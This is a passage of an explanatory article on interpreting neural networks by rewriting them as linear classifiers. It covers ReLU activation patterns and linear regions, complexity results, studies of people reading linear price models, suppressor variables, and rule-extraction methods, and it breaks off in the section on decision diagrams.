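# Explaining neural networks by reducing them to linear classifiers: what counts as a readable unit, and where the method fails

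## Linear classifiers, ReLU networks and the idea of a smallest readable unit

A neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output by passing them through layers of small, similar calculations. Training on examples determines the settings of those calculations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every setting, but will usually learn very little from doing so.

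One response is to rewrite all or part of the network in terms of linear classifiers, which are much simpler. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Linear classifiers look easy to understand, so if a network were equivalent to a modest number of them, combined in a clear way, a person could understand it by going through them one at a time. Several methods attempt this. They differ in which part of the network they rewrite and how much of its behaviour they preserve.

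### The linear classifier

A linear classifier (or linear threshold unit) outputs yes when w·x + b ≥ 0. The input x is a list of numbers, w is a list with one weight for each of them, and w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. The bias b is a single number that sets the threshold, since the output is yes only when the weighted sum is at least −b.

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, so it answers yes when 2x1 − x2 − 1 ≥ 0. The input (2, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which is a yes. The input (0, 1) gives −2, which is a no. The input (1, 1) gives exactly 0, which just counts as a yes. On a graph with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the inputs that score zero form the line x2 = 2x1 − 1. Every point on the line, or below and to the right of it, gets a yes. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more than three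 it is called a hyperplane. Doubling both weights and the bias gives 4x1 − 2x2 − 2 ≥ 0, which is the same classifier, so a weight's size is meaningful only relative to the other weight and the bias.

The threshold unit began as a model of a nerve cell. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when enough of its excitatory connections are active at about the same time, and that a single active inhibitory connection stops it. Their unit counts connections and has no adjustable weights. They proved that in a net without loops, the firing of any neuron is equivalent to a logical expression about which input neurons fired earlier. The expression for a single unit joins with OR every combination of excitatory inputs large enough to exceed the threshold, and adds the condition that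 no inhibitory input is active. McCulloch and Pitts also gave an early account of a smallest unit. They wrote that if psychology ever broke the mind down into ultimate pieces, which they called "psychons", no piece could be smaller than the activity of one neuron.

Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 turned the unit into a classifier with weights fitted to a task. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, tell the sequel: interest in neural networks collapsed after Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a single layer of such units cannot compute some very simple functions. Their best-known example is "exactly one of the two inputs is on". The inputs that should get a yes, (0, 1) and (1, 0), sit at opposite corners of a square, the inputs that should get a no sit at the other two corners, and no straight line puts each pair on its own side. (Huchette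 and colleagues write the unit with > 0 instead of ≥ 0. The choice affects only inputs exactly on the line.)

### From threshold units to a ReLU network

Several layers of units get around the problem, and most such networks now use neurons based on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This is the function R(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron computes w·x + b as a linear classifier does, then applies R. Its output also indicates how far the sum exceeds zero, whereas a threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1. The neuron is on, or active, when its output is positive and off when the output is zero.

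This difference carries over to whole networks. Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural Networks with Linear Threshold Activations*, note that a network of threshold units always computes a function made of flat steps, whereas a ReLU network computes a continuous surface made of flat, tilted pieces. If neurons passed on their sums unchanged, without a step or kink, each layer would only re-weight the previous one, and the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum plus a constant.

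The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers that their neurons produce are the hidden activations. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

N(x) = R(x1) + R(x2) − R(x1 + x2 − 2) − 1

The answer is yes when N(x) ≥ 0. Three inputs show how it behaves:

| Input (x1, x2) | R(x1) | R(x2) | R(x1 + x2 − 2) | N(x) | Answer |
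|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| (3, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The three middle columns are the hidden activations.

### Patterns, regions and the decision boundary

An input's activation pattern lists each hidden neuron as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The input (3, −2) has the pattern 100, and (2, 1) has 111. The input (0, 0) has the pattern 000, which *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) calls trivial. With every hidden neuron off, no information about the input reaches the output, and N outputs only its constant, −1.

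Patterns matter because a ReLU network with a fixed pattern is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Each R either passes its contents along unchanged or outputs zero. With the pattern 100, N(x) reduces to x1 − 1. This formula gives 2 at (3, −2), matching the table, and holds at every other input with the same pattern. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Its edges lie where some neuron switches on or off, and N has three such switching lines, which cut the plane into seven regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that regions defined by pattern are always convex, so a straight segment between two points of a region never leaves it.

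The switching lines of N are straight because its hidden neurons take their inputs directly from x1 and x2. With a second hidden layer, switching lines can bend. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three neurons each, which simplifies to R(y − R(x)) − y. One of the second-layer neurons switches where y = R(x). This line follows the horizontal axis for negative x and climbs diagonally to the right from x = 0. It bends exactly where it meets the switching line of the earlier neuron that computes R(x). Hanin and Rolnick showed that, in general, a later neuron's switching surface can bend only where it crosses that of a neuron in an earlier layer. A neuron deep in a network is therefore a linear classifier of the hidden activations just before it,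 but it usually acts as a linear classifier of the original input only locally, with a different line in each region formed by the earlier layers.

The literature does not agree on what "linear region" means. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use, no two of them equivalent, and on their small network the six give counts from three to seven. Defining regions by activation pattern gives the highest count. Seven patterns occur, but two of them occur only along a half-line, which has no area. Of the five that cover some area, three share the formula −y, so the network uses only three different linear functions. Huchette and colleagues also start from patterns but discard the regions without area. Anyone comparing region counts between papers has to check what each paper counted, although the choice of definition does not change what a ReLU network computes.

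Crossing from one region into the next changes the formula but not necessarily the answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer changes, and for N it lies within the set where N(x) = 0. A boundary can enclose separate islands of yes or no inputs, although small networks can have only a few. In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) proved that almost every network with the dimensions of N, two inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons, has at most one enclosed island of each kind.

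A network can have many linear regions and still have a simple decision boundary. In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2020) trained networks of several sizes on two-dimensional data. When a straight line could separate the two classes, the trained network was almost always a linear classifier in effect, whatever its size. One such network divided the plane into about 50 linear regions, yet its boundary was essentially straight. The lines along which the surplus neurons switched on or off ran parallel to the boundary, where they changed the network's output value but not its classifications. A result on two-dimensional toy data is weak evidence about networks that take thousands of inputs. But it shows that a larger network need not have a more complex yes/no rule, which gives some reason to hope that the rule has a short description even when the network does not.

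### The proposal

Snyder and Vishwanath describe deep networks as black boxes. They break a network's yes/no answer down into AND/OR combinations of simpler classifiers until they reach "atoms" that the method cannot divide further, which are linear classifiers of the input. Their abstract calls these linear classifiers "interpretable", in brackets, without arguing for it, although much of the method's value as an explanation depends on that claim.

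Khalife and colleagues proved that a network of threshold units with two hidden layers can reproduce any function that is constant on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces of the input space. The yes/no answer of a ReLU network is such a function, so some arrangement of linear classifiers matches it exactly. The arrangement needs at most three units per piece, counting edges and corners as pieces. This bound is small for N, but for a network with an astronomical number of pieces it is too large to guarantee an arrangement that a person could read.

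So we need to judge how good a rewriting is, which mostly depends on four questions: what the unit is, whether a person can read it, how many units the rewriting needs, and whether the result matches the network. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. These steps correspond to the first, second and fourth questions. The third has no step of its own, perhaps because it looks like a detail, but it is often the hardest to answer for methods built on linear classifiers.

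The first step in explaining a network is to choose a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have an independent meaning, and allows any function that turns an input into a single number. Three choices are common among methods that work with linear classifiers, and N contains an example of each.

- A neuron. The third hidden neuron of N is on when x1 + x2 exceeds 2, which makes it a linear classifier of the input in its own right. The neurons of later layers take hidden activations as their inputs.
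- A linear piece of the whole function. Among inputs with the pattern 100, N answers yes when x1 − 1 ≥ 0. That too is a linear classifier of x1 and x2, but it is valid only inside its region, and it describes the entire network there, with all three neurons taken together.
- A direction in the hidden activations, meaning a weighted sum of several neurons' outputs. R(x1) + R(x2) is one: it measures the total positive input, which no single neuron of N does. The output of N is another, with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1.

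All three are easy to confuse because they have the form w·x + b, but they differ in what the weights multiply. A weight is only about as clear as the quantity it multiplies, whether that is x1 or a hidden activation, and someone has to explain the hidden activation first.

Early work on interpreting networks mostly took the neuron as its unit. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers then found single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a shift towards directions and other patterns spread over many neurons, with the further requirement that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour connected with its concept. Choosing the wrong unit spoils all the later work. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network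 that stores information in directions that do not line up with its neurons, where studying neurons one by one will reveal little. The paper also argues that, in many cases, some of the units that drive behaviour are products of two vectors, one representing an item and the other the role it fills. If so, looking only at weighted sums may miss some of what networks do.

Readability needs a test, because people usually find the units they propose readable. We can reasonably call a unit readable if someone given it can predict what it will do on a new input and say what each part contributes. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network by whether knowing its mechanisms lets a person predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. The rule x1 − 1 ≥ 0 easily passes the test. A rule with a separate weight for each pixel of a photograph has the same mathematical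 form, but it is much less obvious that anyone could predict its output or say what each weight contributes.

How easy a set of linear classifiers is to read depends on how many there are and how they are combined. If ten are joined by a single OR, the reader can take them one at a time, because any one of them is enough for a yes. If the same ten are nested several levels deep in ANDs and ORs, the reader also has to keep track of how they interact. A list of a million is too long to read even if every entry is clear.

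A claim that a rewriting matches the network must specify the inputs and the measure used. The rewriting may agree with the network on every possible input or only on those in a test set, and it may reproduce the value of N(x) or just its sign. None of these matches guarantees that the rewriting works the way the network does. McCulloch and Pitts noted that many different nets produce the same behaviour, so observed behaviour does not identify the net that caused it. Snyder and Vishwanath claim that their circuit matches the network's labels exactly, and they say that its structure does not resemble the network's.

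## Can people read a linear classifier?

The usual argument that people can read a linear classifier directly is that each input adds its value times its weight to the total, regardless of the other inputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a linear model that estimates apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, that gives 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $840,000.

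The model outputs a price, but it becomes a linear classifier if we only ask whether the price reaches $1 million. The weights stay the same and the bias becomes −1,260,000. The 750-square-foot apartment scores −160,000, so the answer is no, and a reader can easily see from the weights that another 160 square feet or a second bathroom would change it to yes. An extra square foot adds $1,000 in every apartment, whereas in a ReLU network it could add different amounts in different linear regions.

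### Questions that are easy to answer about one threshold unit

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved theorems based on this intuition. They treated one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering questions about its individual decisions takes less computation. They compared perceptrons (linear classifiers), multilayer ReLU networks and a generalised form of decision tree, all with binary inputs and outputs.

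They studied three main questions:

- **Smallest change.** What is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to flip to reverse the answer?
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the answer, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Counting completions.** If some inputs are fixed and the rest are open, how many ways of filling in the open ones get a yes? Dividing by the number of possible ways gives the probability of a yes when a fair coin decides each open input.

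A unit with four on/off inputs might output yes when 5a + 3b + 2c − 4d − 4 ≥ 0. With a, b and c on and d off, the score is 6, so the output is yes. We can find the fewest flips that change it to no by ranking the inputs by how much flipping each one lowers the score. Flipping a lowers it by 5, d by 4, b by 3 and c by 2. Flipping a alone leaves a score of 1, which is still a yes, and no other single flip lowers the score more, so one flip is not enough. Flipping d as well lowers the score to −3, so the smallest change is two flips.

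The same ranking also gives the smallest sufficient reason. We fix inputs from the top of the list, with all the others set to their worst values, until the answer must be yes. Fixing only a is not enough, since turning b and c off and d on gives a score of −3. Fixing a on and d off is enough, because the worst possible score is then 1. So the unit outputs yes because a is on and d is off, whatever the values of b and c.

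There is no such shortcut for counting how many input combinations get a yes. When input a is fixed on, six of the eight ways to set b, c and d get a yes, but a reader can't tell this from the ranking. A person can try every combination of four inputs, but 50 open inputs have more than a quadrillion combinations.

Barceló and colleagues proved how hard each question is in general, and added a fourth, which is to check whether a proposed set of inputs is a sufficient reason:

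| Question | Linear classifier | ReLU network with several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a computer can usually cope with large models. The other labels mark problems for which most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Three of the questions are therefore clearly easier to answer for a linear classifier than for a network, while the fourth, counting, has the same label for both. Counting is still somewhat easier for a linear classifier, because a computer can quickly approximate the count to any chosen accuracy, and can quickly find it exactly when the weights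 are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, neither can be done quickly for networks in general.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the pattern to the question of how many inputs could change while the answer stays the same, as in "you would have been refused even if your income had been higher". This problem takes polynomial time for a perceptron and is NP-complete for a multilayer network.

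These results are solid, but they support a narrower claim than "people can read linear classifiers". They concern the work a computer must do in the worst case, and a computer can rank 10,000 weights in an instant, while a person can't. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that the comparison depends on which questions one picks. For example, decision trees do better than linear classifiers on counting but worse on finding the smallest sufficient reason.

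The advantage is also proven only for a single linear classifier. Barceló and colleagues' proof that questions about neural networks are hard to answer uses the fact that a ReLU network can imitate any formula built from AND, OR and NOT. Linear classifiers joined by ANDs and ORs can express the same formulas, so finding the smallest input change that alters the output is hard for them too. These theorems therefore don't show that turning a network into thousands of linked linear classifiers makes questions about it easier to answer.

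The smallest change may also produce an input that would never occur, such as a studio apartment with four bathrooms. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies explanations that must stay among realistic inputs. If a neural network is used to decide which inputs are realistic, most of the difficulty comes from answering questions about that network, even when the model being explained is a perceptron. The easy answers in the table assume that every combination of input values is worth considering.

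### Three senses of "transparent"

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticized researchers for often calling a model interpretable without saying what they meant. It also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. It distinguished three kinds of transparency, and linear models meet them to different degrees.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can, in a reasonable time, take the input and the weights and work through every calculation that produces the output. The two-weight price model is easily simulatable. Lipton pointed out that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that people's standards differ by only a few orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough inputs fails by anyone's standard, and a compact neural network can be more transparent than such a model. The three-neuron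 network N from the previous section takes about a minute to work through by hand, whereas a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs requires 10,000 multiplications.

Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, so a model with obscure inputs fails however simple its formula is. Lipton thought this a serious problem for linear models in practice, because to match the accuracy of a deep network that works on nearly raw data, they often need heavily engineered inputs, which are harder to understand. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) make a similar point more formally in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. They count linear models among the standard examples of intrinsically interpretable models, but they separate a model's structure from the meaning of its parts, and someone has to supply that meaning.

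Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, and there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Lipton considered this advantage of linear models uncontroversial. But it doesn't help much with explaining a network, because the guarantee covers linear models trained directly, and a linear classifier extracted from a trained network is a product of the network's training.

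*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of models that are meant to be interpretable, still uses Lipton's three senses. It counts linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight "directly indicate contribution". This is correct if "contribution" means contribution to the score. But readers can easily mistake a weight for a fact about the world, and Lipton gave an example of how that goes wrong. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably, frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, so the vaccination weight partly reflects frailty if no other input does. Readers therefore need to know the other inputs to interpret the weight.

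### What happened when people used linear models

Unlike Lipton, who made an argument, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments. They recruited 3,800 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its output. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded prediction on nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour must mostly have come from how the experimenters presented the model.

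The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups that had a model and about 250 in a group that had none. After ten practice apartments, each person with a model guessed what the model would predict for twelve new apartments, saw its predictions, and then estimated the prices themselves.

People who saw the two-input model with visible weights predicted its output with clearly lower error than the other groups, as the experimenters had expected. The second experiment repeated the result. So people can read a small linear model at least in the sense that they can roughly predict its output on a new case.

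With eight inputs, far fewer than a typical neural network has, people who were shown the model's weights became worse at predicting its output than people who saw no weights. They could have computed the output exactly with eight multiplications and a sum, but evidently many did not. The experimenters had not planned this comparison, so it deserves some caution, but the result was the same in both of the first two experiments.

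On ordinary apartments, people also followed the two-input model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights. On average, they would have done better by copying the model's estimates.

The most surprising results concerned the model's mistakes. Neither model considered whether the number of bathrooms made sense for the number of bedrooms. An invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet therefore came out at $1,516,000 in the two-input model. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not. The experimenters then varied the set-up to find out why:

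| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | harmful on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | harmful on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before they saw the model | no significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | two-input model only; half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

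Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. People who could predict the model well may also have anchored on their own accurate guess of its inflated price. The last two experiments fit the distraction account, because the harm disappeared when people looked at the apartment first or when a message told them it was strange.

This result is only limited evidence against linear classifiers as units of explanation. The participants were members of the public doing a short task for $1 to $2.50. They studied one model in one domain, and they had to estimate a number, which is harder than saying which side of a threshold it falls on. A researcher who spends a week on a single classifier is in a much better position, as the experimenters' own work suggests. To design the unusual apartments, the experimenters looked at the weights, noticed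 that the model's weight on extra bathrooms was unreasonably high, and built cases that exploited it. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. So the weights helped people who knew how a linear model works and were looking for faults, but simply displaying them to the participants did not help.

### A large weight on an input that predicts nothing

Someone can understand both inputs of a two-input classifier, calculate its score correctly and still draw a false conclusion from its weights. The best-known example comes from a 2014 brain-imaging paper by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work through the example for a yes/no classifier in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*.

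Suppose that a signal is 1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The first input is the signal with noise added, and the second input is the noise alone:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

If the signal is 1 and the noise is −3, then x1, their sum, is −2 and x2, the noise alone, is −3. The sign of x1 gives the answer no, which is wrong. Subtracting x2 from x1 gives −2 − (−3) = 1, which has the right sign. The weights (1, −1) always cancel the noise, so this classifier never makes a mistake. The two weights are equally large, yet x2 on its own carries no information about the answer, and a classifier that used only x2 would do no better than chance.

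Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a more realistic hypothetical example, where the task is to predict a mental test score from the strength of connections between brain regions. One connection's measurement equals the test score minus the person's head movement in the scanner, and another measures only head movement. Adding the two measurements predicts the score perfectly. Both weights are 1, so a reader would conclude that both connections are strongly related to the test score, although the second measures only head movement.

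The example is not a freak of perfect cancellation. In a more general version, Wilming and colleagues put random noise in both inputs and the signal only in the first. The noise has standard deviations s1 and s2, which measure its spread in each input, and a correlation c between the inputs. The best possible classifier then has weights in the proportion

w1 : w2 = 1 : −c·s1/s2

The second weight, w2, is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Wilming and colleagues use noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 as an example. With those variances and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of w1 to w2 is about 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor, x2, gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude even though it carries no signal. The formula for w2 doesn't depend on how well x2 predicts the answer. When the noise is weakly correlated, w2 is small, so how much this matters in practice depends on the data.

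Whether a suppressor variable like x2 makes the classifier unreadable depends on what the reader wants to know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of "important": an input can influence the model's decision, or it can have a statistical relation to the answer. The paper argues that an input should count as important only if it has that statistical relation. This rule is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which brain regions matter for a task, but it seems too strict for someone who wants to explain a network, because the classifier does use x2 and would be less accurate without it. The weight of −1 correctly shows that raising x2 by 1 while x1 stays the same lowers the score by 1.

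When the noise goes up by 1, both inputs go up by 1 and the score does not change. So the weight on x2 correctly describes the formula but is a poor guide to how the score varies with x2 in the data.

Wilming and colleagues contrast suppressors with confounders, such as a watermark that happens to appear mostly on images of one class. The watermark predicts the class in the training data, but a classifier that relies on it may fail when the watermark is missing. Someone who inspects a network for faults and finds a large weight on an odd-looking input can't tell from the weight alone whether the input is a confounder or a suppressor that the classifier uses to make a useful correction. They therefore can't tell whether deleting the input would help or hurt.

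Even a real statistical relation may not be causal. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have endangered patients with asthma.

A partial remedy for suppressors, proposed by Haufe and colleagues, is to look at the covariance between each input and the classifier's score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the signal-and-noise example, if yes and no are equally common, the covariances are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, which correctly shows that only x1 carries the signal. Brain researchers use this correction. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because classifiers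 often give weight to locations with no relevant signal, merely to cancel noise.

A reader needs the weights to know how the classifier computes its score, and the covariances to know what the score tracks. The covariances can't replace the weights, because a classifier with weights (1, 0) would leave the noise in its score and make mistakes. The covariances also depend on the data, so they can't be worked out from the classifier alone.

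Standard tools for scoring the importance of inputs usually have the same problem. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular tools, including those based on gradients, return the weights when the model is linear. Wilming and colleagues showed that two other common techniques, which measure the loss of accuracy after removing an input or shuffling its values, also assign importance to the suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats the problem as unsolved for common explanation methods.

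### When one linear classifier is readable

People can read a linear classifier only if it has few inputs. In the apartment experiments, seeing the weights helped people when there were two inputs but not when there were eight. A specialist with time and a calculator could surely handle more, but probably not thousands. Setting most of the weights to zero leaves fewer to read, but it may change the answers of a classifier taken from a network.

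The reader also has to know what the inputs mean. If an input is "the output of neuron 212 in layer 5" rather than "bathrooms", someone has to explain the neuron before the reader can understand the classifier.

Weights are comparable only if the inputs have comparable scales. In the price model, the weight for bathrooms is 350 times the weight for square feet, yet area made a larger difference to price among the ten ordinary apartments in the main test. They ranged from 532 to 1,530 square feet, a difference worth $998,000, and from one to two bathrooms, a difference worth $350,000. Measuring the area in square metres would raise its weight to about $10,764 without changing any prediction. Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its input removes this dependence on units. The on/off inputs that Barceló and colleagues assumed avoid the problem, because flipping any input changes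 its value by exactly 1.

Correlated inputs need the most care, because the list of weights doesn't show which inputs are correlated. The eight-input price model has a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which compensates for the overlap between total rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The weight gives the effect of an extra room when the other inputs stay the same, including floor area, which usually increases with the number of rooms. The negative sign looks like an error because larger apartments generally cost more, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that it may have put some people off the model. Requiring all weights to be zero or positive would remove such puzzling signs but not suppressors, since both weights in the head-movement example are positive.

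A linear classifier that takes the pixels of a photograph as inputs meets only one of these conditions. Pixel values share a scale, but there are thousands of them, one pixel means very little by itself, and neighbouring pixels tend to be strongly correlated. People usually deal with this by displaying the weights as a picture and looking for a shape. Brain researchers have long done the same with linear classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) report that the resulting maps are well known to be hard to interpret, which they attribute to correlations between inputs, weak signal and the large number of dimensions.

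## Turning single neurons into logical rules

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a true/false input can be a statement anyone understands, such as "the jacket is red". When all its inputs are statements like this, a linear classifier becomes a logical rule specifying which combinations of true and false statements bring the total up to the threshold. The oldest methods for explaining networks treat each neuron as a threshold unit that outputs true or false, much like the units of McCulloch and Pitts, and write down the rule it follows.

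Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs true when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

The neuron fires when at least two of A, B and not-C are true, so either A or B is enough unless C is true, in which case both are required. This rule gives the right answer for all eight possible inputs and is much easier to read than the weights.

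ReLU neurons often can't be translated into logical rules, according to *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026). For example, a neuron that computes R(A + B) outputs 0, 1 or 2, so replacing its output with true or false would lose information. Most of the methods below therefore apply to networks whose neurons are threshold units or behave almost like them.

### Looking inside the network or querying it from outside

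*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) distinguishes two main families of methods. Decompositional methods explain each neuron and then combine the explanations. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates its outputs. For example, the TREPAN method from the 1990s grows a decision tree from the network's outputs on chosen inputs. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves sets of rules to imitate a network, and can do so without the original training data.

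A surrogate can be as short as its designer wants and works with any kind of neuron, but it can easily miss what is peculiar to the network. Lal and Mithal fitted a simplified version of TREPAN to a network that classified cars by acceptability. The tree matched the network's output on 95.1% of the test cases, but on only 38.5% of the cases that the network got wrong. The second figure is imprecise because the network made few mistakes, but those cases matter most to someone looking for faults in a network.

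### "At least M of these N"

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) took imperfect rules from biology and built a network with a neuron for each term. They trained the network on examples, then extracted corrected rules from its internal structure.

Earlier methods found every set of inputs that was enough to switch a neuron on, and wrote each set as a separate AND rule. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra input. Even with a limit on the search, Towell and Shavlik's version of this approach produced more than 300 rules for each of their two tasks. They noticed that many of the rules could be combined into rules that count how many conditions are true. For instance, four rules that each required a different three of B, C, D and not-E could become the single rule "at least 3 of B, C, D, not-E". Their own method looks for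 such M-of-N rules directly.

Suppose that training has produced a neuron that outputs true when 3.1a + 2.9b + 3c + d ≥ 6. The method has six steps:

1. **Cluster the weights.** Inputs with similar weights form a group, so a, b and c go together and d stays alone.
2. **Average each group.** The rule becomes 3a + 3b + 3c + d ≥ 6.
3. **Drop groups that can't matter.** Together a, b and c contribute 0, 3, 6 or 9. Adding 1 never lifts a total from below 6 to 6 or more, so d goes. A second check also drops any group that never makes a difference to the neuron's answer on the training examples.
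4. **Reset the bias.** The earlier steps may have changed when neurons switch on, so the method retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed. This example needs no adjustment.
5. **Write the rule.** The neuron outputs true when 3 × (the number of true inputs among a, b and c) ≥ 6.
6. **Simplify.** This is exactly "at least two of a, b, c".

A neuron with several groups may need several rules. If more than five would be necessary, the method keeps the weighted sum.

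The final rule matches the averaged neuron on every input, but it disagrees with the original neuron on one of the sixteen. When b and c are true and a and d are false, the original total is 5.9, which is a no, while the rule gives a yes. Averaging caused this disagreement and also hid the effect of d, which decides the original neuron's answer when b and c are true and a is false.

The second check in step 3 can introduce more errors, because a group that never matters in training may matter on other inputs. Resetting the biases may correct some of these errors, but it is meant to classify the training examples correctly, not to copy the network. The method also assumes from the start that every neuron outputs a value close to 0 or 1, and it ignores values in between. Writing and simplifying the rule introduce no further errors.

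Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two tasks with DNA sequences. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, and the other was to find the boundaries of segments that cells cut out when they make proteins. On sequences not used in training, the rules and the networks showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy in either task.

On the training sequences, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% of the time for boundaries. But when the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for boundaries. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting, meaning its dependence on accidents of the training data. That helps a biologist who wants good rules about DNA. But for explaining the network's mistakes, the method has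 the same weakness as the TREPAN tree, even though its rules are extracted from the network's internals.

In one case, the method reduced a promoter network with 3,000 connections to nine rules. The clearest include "at least three of these five DNA letters are in their expected places". But five of the nine are still weighted sums. One adds 5.1 for each match with one pattern and 3.1 for each match with another, subtracts 1.9 for each match with a third and 3.1 for each match with a fourth, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network.

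Rules extracted after training don't have to be approximate, but approximate extraction is still in use. The best rules from *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) are 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes the gap between network and rules in methods like Towell and Shavlik's as irreducible, and proposes networks designed so that a logical formula can match them exactly.

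*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines two properties for checking a set of rules. The set is consistent if some network could satisfy all the rules, and exhaustive if the rules never allow more than one output for an input. An inconsistent set must contain a mistake, but a set that passes both checks could still describe a different network from the one the rules were extracted from.

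### Compiling a neuron exactly

Shi and colleagues translate neurons into decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one true/false input at a time, in a fixed order, until they reach yes or no. Different paths can lead to the same test, so the diagram can be much smaller than a list of all possible input combinations.

To build one for a neuron, we read the inputs in order and keep a running total. For 3a + 3b + 3c + d ≥ 6, the total after a is 0 or 3, and after b it is 0, 3 or 6:

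- A total of 6 is already a yes.
- A total of 0 is a no, because c and d can add at most 4.
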